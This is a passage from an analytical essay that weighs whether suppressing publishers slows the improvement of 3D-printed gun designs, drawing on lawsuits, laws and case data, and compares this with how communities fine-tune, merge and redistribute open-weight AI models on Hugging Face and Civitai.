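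His complaint about geography is stronger. He says he cannot reliably tell whether an anonymous visitor is in California, or whether that visitor is a police officer or licensed manufacturer who may lawfully have the files. If every state could demand such checks, a publisher would have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. California can answer that Wilson's site does check where its members live, though they have to give up their anonymity.

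Holladay also complains that California is punishing him for things he put online years ago, before some of the rules existed. However, the rule on distributing files has applied since 2023, and the state is relying on the files still being available. Its analyst downloaded them again on 7 January 2026, a date presumably chosen because the newest rules had taken effect six days earlier.

His argument about the words "promote" and "facilitate" is stronger. California wants the court to read them broadly, to include making illegal gun-making easier. A web page that reviews a printed gun, or a news article that links to one, might do that. A publisher who can't tell what the law prohibits may decide to publish nothing.

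Holladay says he has stopped publishing any new gun-related work, has held back finished designs and would resume at once if the court protected him. CTRLPEW LLC has also stopped, and a licensed gun manufacturer in Florida says it has lost a source of new models.

Holladay's statement is the clearest by any designer since 2013 that legal pressure has stopped new releases. He has a reason to make it, because a plaintiff seeking a court order must show an injury. But lying would be risky, since one new release under his name would disprove the claim.

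The effect on the network is harder to judge. Holladay designed only a small part of the collection, so losing him as a designer makes little difference. His website matters more, because it was the main guide to new releases and beginners relied on it. He doesn't claim that anyone else has stopped, including Elik, a more prolific designer.

Neither case had reached a final decision by 1 May 2026. California had asked the San Francisco court for a preliminary injunction, which would restrict the defendants while the case continued. The Florida case was still at the stage of written complaints.

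### Printers and plastic

Some officials have focused on the products a person needs to use a design file. These are harder to copy than the files, and officials can locate the companies that sell them.

San Diego County had already tried this against Defense Distributed, which sells a computer-controlled milling machine as well as files. The county sued with the legal arm of a gun safety group, and in March 2025 a California court ordered the organisation and its related companies to stop selling the machine in the state, Giffords (2025) announced. Judge Loren Freestone found that they had probably tried to get around the law by renaming the machine, according to Courthouse News, so he wrote the order to cover similar machines too. Such an order is harder to enforce against files, because a publisher can give a renamed file to thousands of people before a court hears about it, whereas shipments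 of heavy machines to Californian addresses can be traced.

New York passed a law on 3D printers themselves. In *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, an Associated Press report from June 2026, Lieb described the law as the first of its kind and wrote that legislation in two of the most populous states could require printers to include technology that blocks gun printing. California was still considering its version in late August, according to Stevenson (2026) in *Why US States Are Pursuing 3D Printer Gun-Detection Laws*.

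Stevenson, who writes for a 3D printing news site, thinks blocking gun parts at the printer is close to impossible, because the printer would have to examine every job and decide whether the shape was part of a weapon. He accepts that a printer could recognise particular shapes, but expects determined people to find ways around this. His readers make and sell printers, so he is not neutral, but his technical objection is serious because many gun parts look like ordinary brackets or tubes when separated from the gun.

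Such a law could still do some good if it stopped a curious 14-year-old, even if an experienced designer could avoid it. But it would burden everyone else who owns a printer, particularly if the software often rejected harmless objects. A rule for new printers would also leave out the many printers people already have.

On 5 October 2026 San Diego County sued Polymaker, one of the largest makers of filament, the plastic that printers melt and shape. Some headlines named the state as the plaintiff because the county's lawyers filed the suit on behalf of the people of California. Polymaker is based in Shanghai and runs its American business from Houston.

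The county's theory depends on how Polymaker advertised. California regulates "firearm precursor parts", which include items that a company markets to the public for use as the main body of a gun. The county argues that Polymaker turned harmless plastic into a regulated part by promoting it to gun enthusiasts, according to Tom's Hardware's *State of California sues 3D printer filament company Polymaker*. Edwards (2026), writing for a gun rights site, also presents the case as one about marketing in *San Diego County Sues Filament Maker Over Its 2A Ties*.

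The county's theory is a clever way to regulate goods that also have innocent uses, a problem European governments face with the FGC-9. It treats a spool of plastic as regulated only when a company sells it for making guns, so companies that sell the same plastic for toys need not change anything.

Even if the county wins, the plastic would stay on sale. Polymaker can presumably change its advertising, and a person who wants to print a gun can buy the same material from a company that never mentions guns. The suit could end some commercial ties between ordinary manufacturers and the gun-printing movement, but it would not make the guns much harder to print.

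*New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company that sells* (Sharp, 2026) describes the county's most alarming evidence: this spring, police found printed guns and spools of Polymaker's filament in the home workshop of a 16-year-old whom they suspected of planning a school shooting. The spools show what he used, but to connect them with the county's theory, one would also want to know whether he had ever seen the advertisements.

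## The argument that suppressing publishers does not stop improvement

When several states tried to stop Cody Wilson from sharing gun files in 2018, he answered that they were too late. According to Reason, he told a television reporter that "the files are in the public domain and you cannot take them back". Enthusiasts have a slogan for this, "Can't stop the signal", and they usually mean more by it than that old files will stay online. They mean that printed guns will go on getting better whatever happens to the people who publish them. In steps, the argument is:

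1. Nobody can recall a design file once many people have copies.
2. Many people have the skill to improve designs.
3. Their reasons for doing so survive suppression, and may grow stronger under it.
4. The tools and materials they need are ordinary goods.
5. Therefore, action against a publisher cannot stop improvement.

The conclusion is plausible if the premises are true. But "cannot stop" is a weaker claim than the popular reading of the case, that suppression made no difference. None of the four premises is about speed, so even if all of them are true, a takedown could still delay designers by several years. Even Reason, which sympathises with the designers, accepts that governments can make gun printing "inconvenient".

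### What people have copied

The claim about copies has the best evidence. *Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web*, cited in *Printing Violence* (2025) by the gun control group Everytown, found more than 1,000 different designs in 2,100 places on the open web by April 2023. Some were on mainstream file-sharing services. One popular site claims over 15,000 downloads of a single hybrid pistol. No court could reach all of these copies, and Everytown, which wants more laws against sharing the files, admits that police may never eliminate the traffic.

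However, the files that thousands of people copy are finished ones. Designers also depend on unfinished versions, test reports and old conversations about why something broke, which few outsiders have reason to save. An account ban or a police raid could destroy them. Nobody outside the networks knows how much has disappeared this way. The permanence of copies is therefore a good reason to expect that the FGC-9 will always be available, but a weaker reason to expect that a better gun will follow it.

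### How many people can do the difficult work

Most of the Gatalog's 150 or more designs are by people other than the three men California has sued, which suggests that design skill is fairly widespread. The Brazilian carbine of 2024 suggests the same. But most of the Gatalog's designs are for frames, and even in a network with many designers, users may rely on the work of very few.

Police cases show some sign of this. Rueben Dass, who studies political violence in Singapore, has collected reports of printed guns from around the world. In *Gen-Zs and Ghost Guns* (2025), he reports that the FGC-9 is still the most common, although designers have since released guns that are supposedly easier to make. He thinks the likely reason is the fame of its designer, JStark1809. If so, one team's work from 2020 and 2021 still matters more to users than most of what the wider movement has done since.

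A hypothetical example shows why it matters who is removed. Suppose a network has ten designers, each of whom maintains one gun and improves it twice a year, for a total of 20 improvements a year. One designer also hosts everyone's files. Another designed a component used in his own gun and five others. For each of those five guns, one of the two yearly improvements requires a change to the component that only its designer understands it well enough to make.

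If the police arrest the host, the site disappears, but the other nine members have copies and set up a new site within a month. The network loses the two improvements the host would have made that year and still makes the other 18.

If the police arrest the component's designer instead, every file stays online, but the network loses his two improvements and one from each of the five guns that use his component, so it makes only 13 improvements.

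| Who is gone | Files online the next day | Files online after a month | Improvements that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | All | All | 20 |
| The host | None | All | 18 |
| The component's designer | All | All | 13 |

The network lost more than three times as many improvements because of the second arrest as because of the first, but someone who watched only the website would conclude that the first was a disaster and the second had no effect.

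The result depends on the assumptions. If the component's designer had left notes the others could work from, his arrest would have prevented only two improvements, the same number as the host's. If nobody had kept copies, losing the host would have been much worse. The real case closest to the second arrest is JStark's death, though he had already published the revised FGC-9 and its guide. As in the example, nobody can observe the improvements he would have made.

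### Motives under pressure

Some designers seem to enjoy opposition. JStark's death made him a martyr, and Everytown reproduces posts in which designers joke about police photographs of seized guns made from their files. According to Everytown, the US Department of Commerce generally treats posting a gun's design file where foreigners can get it as an illegal export, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Some people post the files anyway, but this shows resolve only if they expect to be prosecuted, and a designer who uses a pseudonym may not.

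This evidence is limited because it comes from the people who carried on. A hobbyist who quietly gave up after a friend's arrest does not post jokes about it or talk to reporters. Alexander Holladay's statement that he has stopped publishing is on record only because he went to court.

Designers also have different motives, so pressure probably affects them differently. Someone who thinks gun laws are tyranny may see a lawsuit as proof, while a weekend hobbyist has a great deal to lose and other hobbies to turn to. Suppression might therefore leave a smaller and more committed group, and it is unclear whether that group would design better guns.

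### Ordinary goods

Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that the number of 3D printers in the world had grown from an estimated 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million. These printers also make toys and prosthetic limbs, so restricting them would affect millions of people with no interest in guns. That would be much harder politically than shutting down a website.

But which goods are ordinary depends on the place and time. The best example is Myanmar, where resistance fighters made hundreds of FGC-9s in 2022 and 2023, according to the BBC's *Print and shoot*. The gun cost less than a tenth of the black-market price of a machine gun. Many of the groups have since stopped making it. Their leaders told BBC Burmese that the junta tightly controls imports of essential materials, and the groups have also obtained better weapons.

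It is hard to tell which of these reasons mattered more, and a military government at war can ration goods in ways that a democracy would not accept. But production fell even though the files remained available throughout.

The premise is also much less true of the United States than it sounds. Most printed guns there have factory-made parts, and the companies that sell those parts can be located and have assets they could lose in court.

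### The missing comparison

Even if all four premises were solid, they would only give reasons to expect improvement to continue. They would not show whether suppression slowed it, because nobody observed how fast designs would have improved without suppression.

The historical record can't show whether the State Department's letter to Defense Distributed lengthened the seven years between the Liberator and the FGC-9. The FGC-9 might have appeared in 2020 even without the letter. Alternatively, an unhindered Defense Distributed might have attracted the best designers and produced a similar gun by 2017, in which case the letter caused a three-year delay.

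The case is also weak evidence about what completely suppressing a publisher would do, because Defense Distributed was only partly suppressed. It stopped posting files for about five years, but it stayed in business, went to court, kept its famous leader and then started publishing again.

Meanwhile, printers were getting much cheaper and better. If better printers had doubled the pace of design while suppression halved it, the pace would have stayed the same, and an observer might well have concluded that suppression did nothing.

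JStark was still trying to buy rifle parts in March 2018 and released the FGC-9 two years later, so about five of the seven years between the Liberator and the FGC-9 had passed before its main designer properly started. The delay seems to have depended less on how long such a gun takes to design than on how long it took for someone with his skills and obsession, but no barrel, to try. If Defense Distributed had been open and busy, it might have drawn him in sooner, but it might also have set him to work on guns for Americans, who could buy the barrel. He said he might have joined Wilson if things had gone differently in 2018, so suppression may have brought the FGC-9 forward.

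Yearly counts of designs do not show whether suppressing publishers stops improvement. A chart that Everytown reproduces from the 2023 search shows fewer plans from 2017 and 2018, then growth from 2019 and a surge in 2021 and 2022. Neither the State Department's 2013 demand nor the court order against DEFCAD, which came at the end of July 2018, explains a fall that began in 2017. The surge followed the founding of Deterrence Dispensed, but it also followed several years of falling printer prices and coincided with a pandemic that kept hobbyists at home, so it is not clear evidence that suppression failed.

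The counts have problems too. The researchers could presumably find only plans that were still online when they looked, so plans that disappeared early would make the early years seem less active than they were. The counts also don't measure quality, so a thousand mediocre frames would raise them more than one FGC-9 would.

### Whether better designs changed behaviour

Very few people may use a design, even if it is available to everyone. Governments mostly care about use, so a separate question is whether better designs have led more people to make guns or to do something different with them.

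The most careful list, compiled by the Canadian terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, covers 35 cases involving extremists from January 2017 to 1 June 2024. Each case had to involve a clear intent to use 3D printing to make guns or accessories, and a right-wing ideological motive. Possessing files could meet the first criterion, and in 12 cases the suspects had nothing more. The second criterion excludes ordinary criminals, hobbyists and other kinds of extremists, and Veilleux-Lepage also dropped three cases in which the ideology was unclear.

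There were two cases before 2020, then four in 2020, eight in each of the next two years and 11 in 2023. The rise is consistent with better designs attracting extremists, but it could have other causes. Veilleux-Lepage found cases mainly by reading newspapers in six languages, and press interest in printed guns grew over the same years. Britain has nine of the 35 cases, perhaps partly because its prosecutors readily use terrorism law against people who possess the files.

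The types of gun involved are better evidence than the number of cases. The gun was an FGC-9 or a variant in at least 15 of the 23 cases in which somebody clearly tried to make or get a printed gun. Growing press interest would raise the number of reported cases, but it does not easily explain why most of them involved this design. The FGC-9 very probably changed what extremists tried to make. It is less clear whether it armed people who would otherwise have had no gun, because the suspects in six of the 23 cases also had conventional guns.

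Dass has a larger collection, with 325 cases of every kind from 2013 to August 2025. He looked closely at 80 involving people aged 24 or under, and somebody fired a gun in only eight of them, mostly by accident or without planning to. That low count is weak evidence of low risk, because most cases enter the collection through an arrest, which police often made before the suspect could use the gun. Dass also relies on press reports, and he warns that many cases probably go unreported.

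His finding that the FGC-9 remains popular may be more useful. If users still prefer a gun from 2020 to easier ones that came later, several years of further improvement have not yet changed much about what they do. That would weaken both the case for worrying about each new release and the claim that suppression failed because releases continued.

Police figures show fast growth from a very low base. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024) analysed 186 cases from press and police reports and found a marked rise from 2021. Everytown's data from 20 US cities show a little over 30 printed guns in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024, according to the Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025).

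Those 300 guns are a small share of the crime guns police recover. According to Michigan Public's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025), Everytown's wider data cover nearly 350,000 crime guns from more than 50 cities over the same five years. That is roughly 70,000 a year, and if the 20 cities accounted for a third of them, printed guns made up between 1% and 2% of the crime guns their police recovered in 2024. Some of the growth may come from officers learning to recognise a printed frame. Federal figures do not help, because they combine printed guns with other home-made guns.

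The American figures are also weak evidence about design. Printed frames became more common just as the government was restricting kits, and both Everytown and California think buyers switched from kits to printed frames. A person who prints a frame because the kit seller has closed is responding to a change in the law, and an older frame design might have worked just as well.

### The case for acting anyway

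Suppressing publishers can be worthwhile if it reduces the number of guns that dangerous people make, even if the designs get better every year.

One reason to expect this is that printing a gun is still difficult. Basra told the BBC that it is not as easy as printing a sheet of A4. Dass describes a 17-year-old in Singapore who planned attacks on mosques in early 2025. An American gun maker suggested that he print a weapon, but he dropped the idea because of cost and technical problems. The difficulty of the work, rather than a lack of files, seems to have stopped him, but the case suggests that modest obstacles can deter a would-be attacker with limited patience from printing a gun. Making files and guides harder to find would add another obstacle.

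Everytown argues that bans on unlicensed gun-making strongly deter people who usually follow the law. It does not measure this effect, and it says that determined lawbreakers will still find the files. The argument is strongest for teenagers, who may be curious rather than committed and often depend on a parent's or school's printer. Everytown suggests that schools and libraries should be the first to install software that blocks the printing of gun parts.

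Liability has the best record. Polymer80, which sold over 200,000 gun kits in California in six years, has shut down. Everytown reports that police recoveries of its guns fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024, after lawsuits and new rules. *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) gives figures from the governor's office for ghost guns of all kinds. Recoveries in California fell by 17% in 2025 and have fallen by 37% since 2021. Some of this decline must be general, since recoveries of crime guns fell overall. But Wilson, who had reason to deny it, told Reason that Joe Biden had largely won the fight over ghost guns and that much of the trade in kits was dead.

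I think this is the most important evidence in favour of suppression, but it is limited because Polymer80 sold physical goods. Unlike the publisher of a file, it could not hand its stock to a thousand strangers before it closed. The success against kits is a good reason to pursue people who sell parts, but only a weak reason to expect the same result from pursuing people who give away designs.

Controls on ammunition and production do not depend on suppressing the files. Soon after the Liberator, Walther (2014) argued in *Printing Insecurity* that existing arms controls were adequate for printed guns, as long as someone monitored the technology. The FGC-9 has since made controls on gun parts less effective in Europe, but a builder there still cannot lawfully buy cartridges for an unlicensed gun. That rule is a real obstacle, though probably not a complete one. Dass mentions a 23-year-old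 Italian who tried to make both an FGC-9 and his own ammunition.

### Objections from advocates and printer makers

Matthew Larosiere, who wrote one of the guides the BBC examined, says that what he shares is "just information". This is a serious objection to laws on files and guides, because a law broad enough to cover a useful guide may also cover journalism, art and research, but it is a much weaker objection to rules on selling barrels or cartridges. Larosiere also told the BBC he thanked God that nobody had used such information in a massacre, which suggests he sees the risk but thinks governments should not reduce it by restricting information.

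Gun-rights groups say such measures burden the wrong people. John Commerford, who runs the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, told Lieb that they restrict only responsible Americans who follow the law. Everytown also expects bans on home gun-making to work mainly on people who obey laws, but the two sides disagree about whether that effect is worthwhile. Commerford has in mind an adult exercising a right, while Everytown is also thinking of a 14-year-old who would have stopped if that had been easier than continuing.

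Requiring 3D printers to block gun parts would, in theory, avoid relying on anyone's obedience. Everytown points out that makers of colour printers long ago adopted technology to block counterfeit money. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a country has a few banknotes, their designs rarely change, and their issuer wants machines to recognise them. Gun parts come in thousands of shapes, and their designers don't want machines to recognise them.

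Experts disagree about whether it can work. An employee of Physna, a company that makes software for comparing shapes, told Lieb that the technology is ready, but his company might profit from the requirement. Decker's association supports the legislation, yet Decker says "it's not going to work" and calls it more of a political statement. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects the software to reject harmless objects such as pipes. Mir also worries about privacy, because a printer that sends each design to an outside service for checking would expose people's unpublished work.

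New York and California have passed such laws. New York's will not require blocking before 2029, and the date will move if an expert group finds that the technology is not ready. California's governor signed a similar bill in September 2026 (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*). Its main requirement cannot start until ASTM, a standards organisation, defines how detection should work. In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026) predicts that this will never happen, because he thinks reliable detection is impossible, and so he regards the law as harmless. He may be too confident, since a standard could accept some errors. Even with a good standard, the law would exempt printers that people already own (Udinmwen, 2026, *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*).

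## How communities modify open-weight AI models

Developers download open-weight AI models, change them and share the results, much as gun designers do with design files. Gun designers leave few records of who built on whose work, but the developers' activity is much easier to measure because most of them use one website, Hugging Face. It counts each model's downloads and lets uploaders name the earlier model they started from.

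### Weights, base models and fine-tuning

An AI model such as a chatbot or an image generator is a very long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer runs the calculation on an example, such as a sentence with the next word missing, measures the error in the answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished weights hold nearly everything the model has learned and can be stored in ordinary files.

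A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can refuse a customer or change the model at any time. It gives up that control when it publishes the weights, because anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it at home and keep modifying it.

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most developers start from a base model that someone else has trained. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change what it does. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of someone who fine-tunes an image model on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock. The model can already draw animals, so this takes far less data and computing than the original training.

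Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is still expensive because the computer must store extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. Most hobbyists could not afford to do this with the biggest models, but there is a cheaper method.

### Why modification is cheap

Much of a model consists of large grids of weights called matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights, and ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them.

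A low-rank adapter leaves the original matrix alone and adds a correction to it. The correction must also have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, but the developer doesn't train each of its entries separately. Instead, the computer gets the correction by multiplying two thin matrices:

new matrix = W + B × A

Here W is the original matrix, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The 8 is the adapter's rank. Training changes only B and A, which together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16,777,216 in W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula for this count, the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions.

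An adapter is similar to a multiplication table, where ten numbers down the side and ten along the top determine all 100 entries. Those 20 numbers can only produce tables in which each entry is the product of its row and column numbers. An adapter of rank 8 adds together eight such tables, so it cannot make every possible change to the matrix.

This limit seems to matter less than one might expect. According to *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning on four language models of the time. On GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, they cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000 but the memory needed by only a factor of three, because the computer still has to load and run the whole base model. Adapters therefore make modification practical mainly for people who can already run the model.

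They also make the results easy to share. At two bytes per number, the matrix above takes up about 34 megabytes and its adapter about 0.13. But an adapter only works with the base model it was made for, so users need a copy of both.

### Adapters, merging and compression

Users can attach, remove or swap adapters without changing the base model. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) also describes ways to mix several adapters so that a model can handle new tasks.

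Merging combines two or more whole models into one. In the simplest version, a developer averages their corresponding weights, so weights of 0.2 and 0.4 become 0.3. This requires no new training data and little computing. It generally works best when the models descend from the same base, because otherwise weights in the same position may have unrelated functions. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models that were derived from one base model in Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, through further training, merging, or both.

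Compression, or quantisation, stores each weight less precisely. Cutting each weight from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size, so a model that needed a server may run on a laptop, where more people can use it. Compression adds no new capabilities, and the rounding usually reduces quality somewhat, though developers try to preserve the model's behaviour.

Some modified versions also drop the safety training that the original developer gave the model.

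### How many modified models exist

Hugging Face took over 1,000 days from March 2022, when it began recording upload dates, to reach its first million models, and 335 days to add the second million, according to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025). It had 2.96 million by August 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report.

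These totals include base models, abandoned experiments and many models with no recorded parent. *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated Hugging Face table probably from 2026, gives a better idea of the number of derivatives. It lists about 424,000 derivatives of models from the 20 publishers whose models people modify most, and just over half are adapters. The true number must be higher, because other publishers' models also have derivatives and uploaders don't always name a parent.

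Here are four of the largest publishers in the table, along with Runway, whose withdrawn image model comes up below.

| Publisher | Recorded derivatives | Adapters | Other fine-tuned models | Compressed versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 |
| Google | 74,703 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 |
| Black Forest Labs | 38,823 | 37,779 | 812 | 211 |
| Meta (without its older Facebook account) | 38,818 | 13,225 | 21,056 | 3,597 |
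| Runway | 3,334 | 2,739 | 591 | 4 |

Other counts of Qwen's derivatives differ widely. In August, Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba claims more than 300,000. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compared this with Hugging Face's count of 151,448. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted over 113,000 Qwen derivatives but more than 200,000 models that mentioned Qwen in their tags. Constellation Research quotes the company's finding that developers added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026.

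A new derivative is not necessarily an improvement. It might be a useful medical model, a student's homework or another compressed copy of the same file. The AI Wire reports that 85.6% of models on the site have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Most uploads probably matter to almost nobody except the uploader, so the number of derivatives is a better measure of how easy models are to modify than of how fast they are improving.

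### How models descend from one another

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) contains the most detailed family trees of models. It uses the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to link each model to any parent its uploader had named.

One example is a language model from IBM with 146 descendants. It had 18 direct children, 13 compressed and five fine-tuned. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own, but their lines extended the tree to five generations. Many families have this shape, with a popular base model, many direct derivatives and a few lines that go further. The longest lines in the data run to nearly 40 generations.

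A line of 40 generations is good evidence that people build on strangers' work, but it doesn't show that the 40th model is better than the first. Laufer and colleagues compared the models' descriptions and labels, not their performance. They found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. Developers who start from the same base seem to change it in similar ways, which suggests they share goals or tools.

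Documentation gets worse with each round of modification. A derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and around 30% of derivatives have descriptions with wording that suggests software wrote them. Developers therefore receive a model's complete weights, often without an explanation of how somebody made them. They can fine-tune the model without knowing why its maker chose each setting, so the missing explanation matters more to someone who wants to find out why a model fails.

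In about 15% of 320,065 parent-child model pairs, the derivative had a different licence from its parent, usually a more permissive one. Some of these new licences may break the terms of the old ones. Laufer and colleagues think the pull towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. That seems plausible, though some uploaders may not have read the original licence.

All of this depends on uploaders naming the parent model honestly. The trees also put different sizes of the same company's model in unrelated families, so they leave out some connections.

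### How concentrated the ecosystem is

A great many people modify open-weight models, but most of them start from the work of a few companies. In the table above, Qwen accounts for nearly a third of the derivatives credited to the top 20 publishers, and the top four publishers account for about two-thirds.

The concentration looks even greater among new language models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted the derivatives that named one of about 1,500 prominent models as a base. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and most copies that were only repackaged for home use. Qwen's share of each month's new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

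The 69% is higher than Qwen's share in the table because it covers one month and only language models, while the table includes image models and derivatives from earlier years. Lambert and Brand campaign for investment in open models, and a finding that one Chinese company dominates helps their case. But Hugging Face's figures support the same finding, and Lambert and Brand disclose flaws in their data, such as a spike in June 2024 that was mostly spam.

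Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal logs to study downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day to limit the effect of automated software. Companies' share of downloads fell from around 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated individuals' share rose from 17% to 39%. Downloads became less concentrated for several years, then began to grow more concentrated again in 2025 as the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek attracted more users.

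New intermediaries also appeared. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models to run more efficiently received over 22% of recent downloads. The AI Wire reports that in 2026, Qwen itself had published only 54 of the 28,531 versions of its models in one format popular on home computers.

Hugging Face wrote in March 2026 that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads, but this is probably wrong. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for a sample of 2,875 models, built from each week's top 200 over five years, and Hugging Face seems to have confused that sample with the top 200 models overall. Downloads are still very concentrated, since 2,875 models are about 0.3% of those in the study.

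Individuals' models can receive a large share of downloads, but individuals depend on companies for the base models they modify. For example, a person with a good home computer can make an adapter for Qwen but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

### Image models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues studied harmful uses of these methods. They looked for publicly shared image models modified to depict a particular real person, often without any sign of consent.

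Researchers began by collecting every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site popular with people who make AI images. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, 80% of them adapters, and they had been downloaded 14.9 million times in about two years. The tag also included models of people who aren't widely known. More than 1,000 of the models had labels linking their subjects to Instagram, and at least one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

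The researchers then examined 15,349 modified versions of two families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged from each model's name and description whether it was meant to depict a real person. About 2,080 were, and 96% of these depicted women.

The researchers did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they could not check what the models produced. They also could not tell how many people used the models, since one download might lead to no pictures or to thousands. They judged gender mainly from names, and they could not see models that people shared privately.

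Sexual intent is harder to measure. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had more explicit tags. The true share made for sexual content is probably higher, because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to keep such words out of their tags.

A small group of accounts uploaded many of the models. The "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975, while about half had uploaded only one. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning the most active accounts could help. This would presumably slow new uploads for a while, but people would keep the models they had already downloaded, and making another adapter takes little time or skill.

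New base models may matter more than any single uploader. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, when the company Black Forest Labs released Flux. In December, 44% of new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people. Civitai was growing anyway, so Flux may not have caused the whole increase, but it gave people who wanted such pictures a better model to start from.

The sites' rules may also have affected what users uploaded. Models of real people made up about 18% of the Civitai sample and 4% of the Hugging Face sample. Hugging Face bans content published without the consent of the people it shows, while Civitai's policy was looser. The two sites also attract different users, and the researchers sampled them differently, so the rules can't explain the whole difference. Stronger evidence is that the researchers found no models on Civitai that produced photorealistic pictures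 of real children, which the site strictly prohibited. A host that enforces a rule can apparently keep some material off its own pages, even if it can't control private copies.

### What followed when publishers and hosts withdrew models

The best-known early case is LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023 and offered only to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating. Within weeks, hobbyists had compressed versions running on laptops, and researchers at Stanford had fine-tuned the smallest model into a chatbot.

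Not all of this was due to the leak, because university researchers could also get the weights by applying to Meta. The case also stopped being a test of takedown requests after about five months, when Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use. Developers then had little reason to use a leaked copy of an older model. By 2026 most of them had stopped using Meta's models, probably far more because of Qwen's success than because of any takedown request.

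The second case is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022. Its publisher, Runway, removed it from Hugging Face in late August 2024 without publicly explaining why. Other users soon uploaded copies to the same site.

Hawkins and colleagues reported that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was being downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face a few months after Runway had withdrawn it. Longpre and colleagues ranked models created between August 2024 and August 2025 by downloads. One copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second, behind DeepSeek's R1, and another came fifth. Together, the two copies received 3.5% of the downloads.

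These figures may overstate how many people were still using the model. Old software often downloads a standard model automatically, and Longpre and colleagues tried to exclude such traffic by ignoring models more than a year old. But the new copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 counted as new models, so this filter would not have excluded them even though the weights dated from 2022.

The copies mattered because many other models depended on them. In the table of derivatives, 3,334 models still name one of Runway's two models as their base, and 82% of these are adapters, which cannot work without it. If every copy had disappeared, years of other people's work would have become useless to anyone who had not already saved the base model.

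However, Runway does not seem to have tried to remove the copies, and the model's licence allowed people to share them. The episode shows that a community can easily replace a missing host when nobody objects. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a publisher or government pursued every copy.

The Runway case is also poor evidence that withdrawal did not affect improvement, because Flux, a better alternative, came out in the same month. Its publisher's models now have more than ten times as many recorded derivatives as Runway's. Developers who wanted better pictures had a reason to switch even without the withdrawal.

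*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that the hosting site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, about 0.2% of its collection. These labels do not show what a model can do or why people want it. Still, removing one model out of thousands is unlikely to have much effect on someone looking for any of them.

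None of these withdrawals interrupted the supply of new base models, which fewer organisations control than any other part of the system. TNW reports that the Chinese government has been weighing limits on overseas access to the country's best models, which could interrupt that supply. If it imposed them, developers abroad could still modify the more than 460 models Alibaba has already released, but they would have to wait for somebody else to train a better one.

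## How far gun designs and open model weights are alike

A gun designer who lost everyone else's files could still draw a new design from scratch, but a developer who fine-tunes AI models could not afford to replace the base model, because training a strong new one takes a large company's money. Although printed guns and open-weight models are alike in many other ways, this difference limits what the history of printed guns can teach about open-weight models.

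### Who has compared them

Detailed comparisons of gun designs and open model weights are hard to find, so most of the point-by-point analysis below is original, and critics have not yet examined it. Writers who mention both have mostly asked whether computer code counts as speech.

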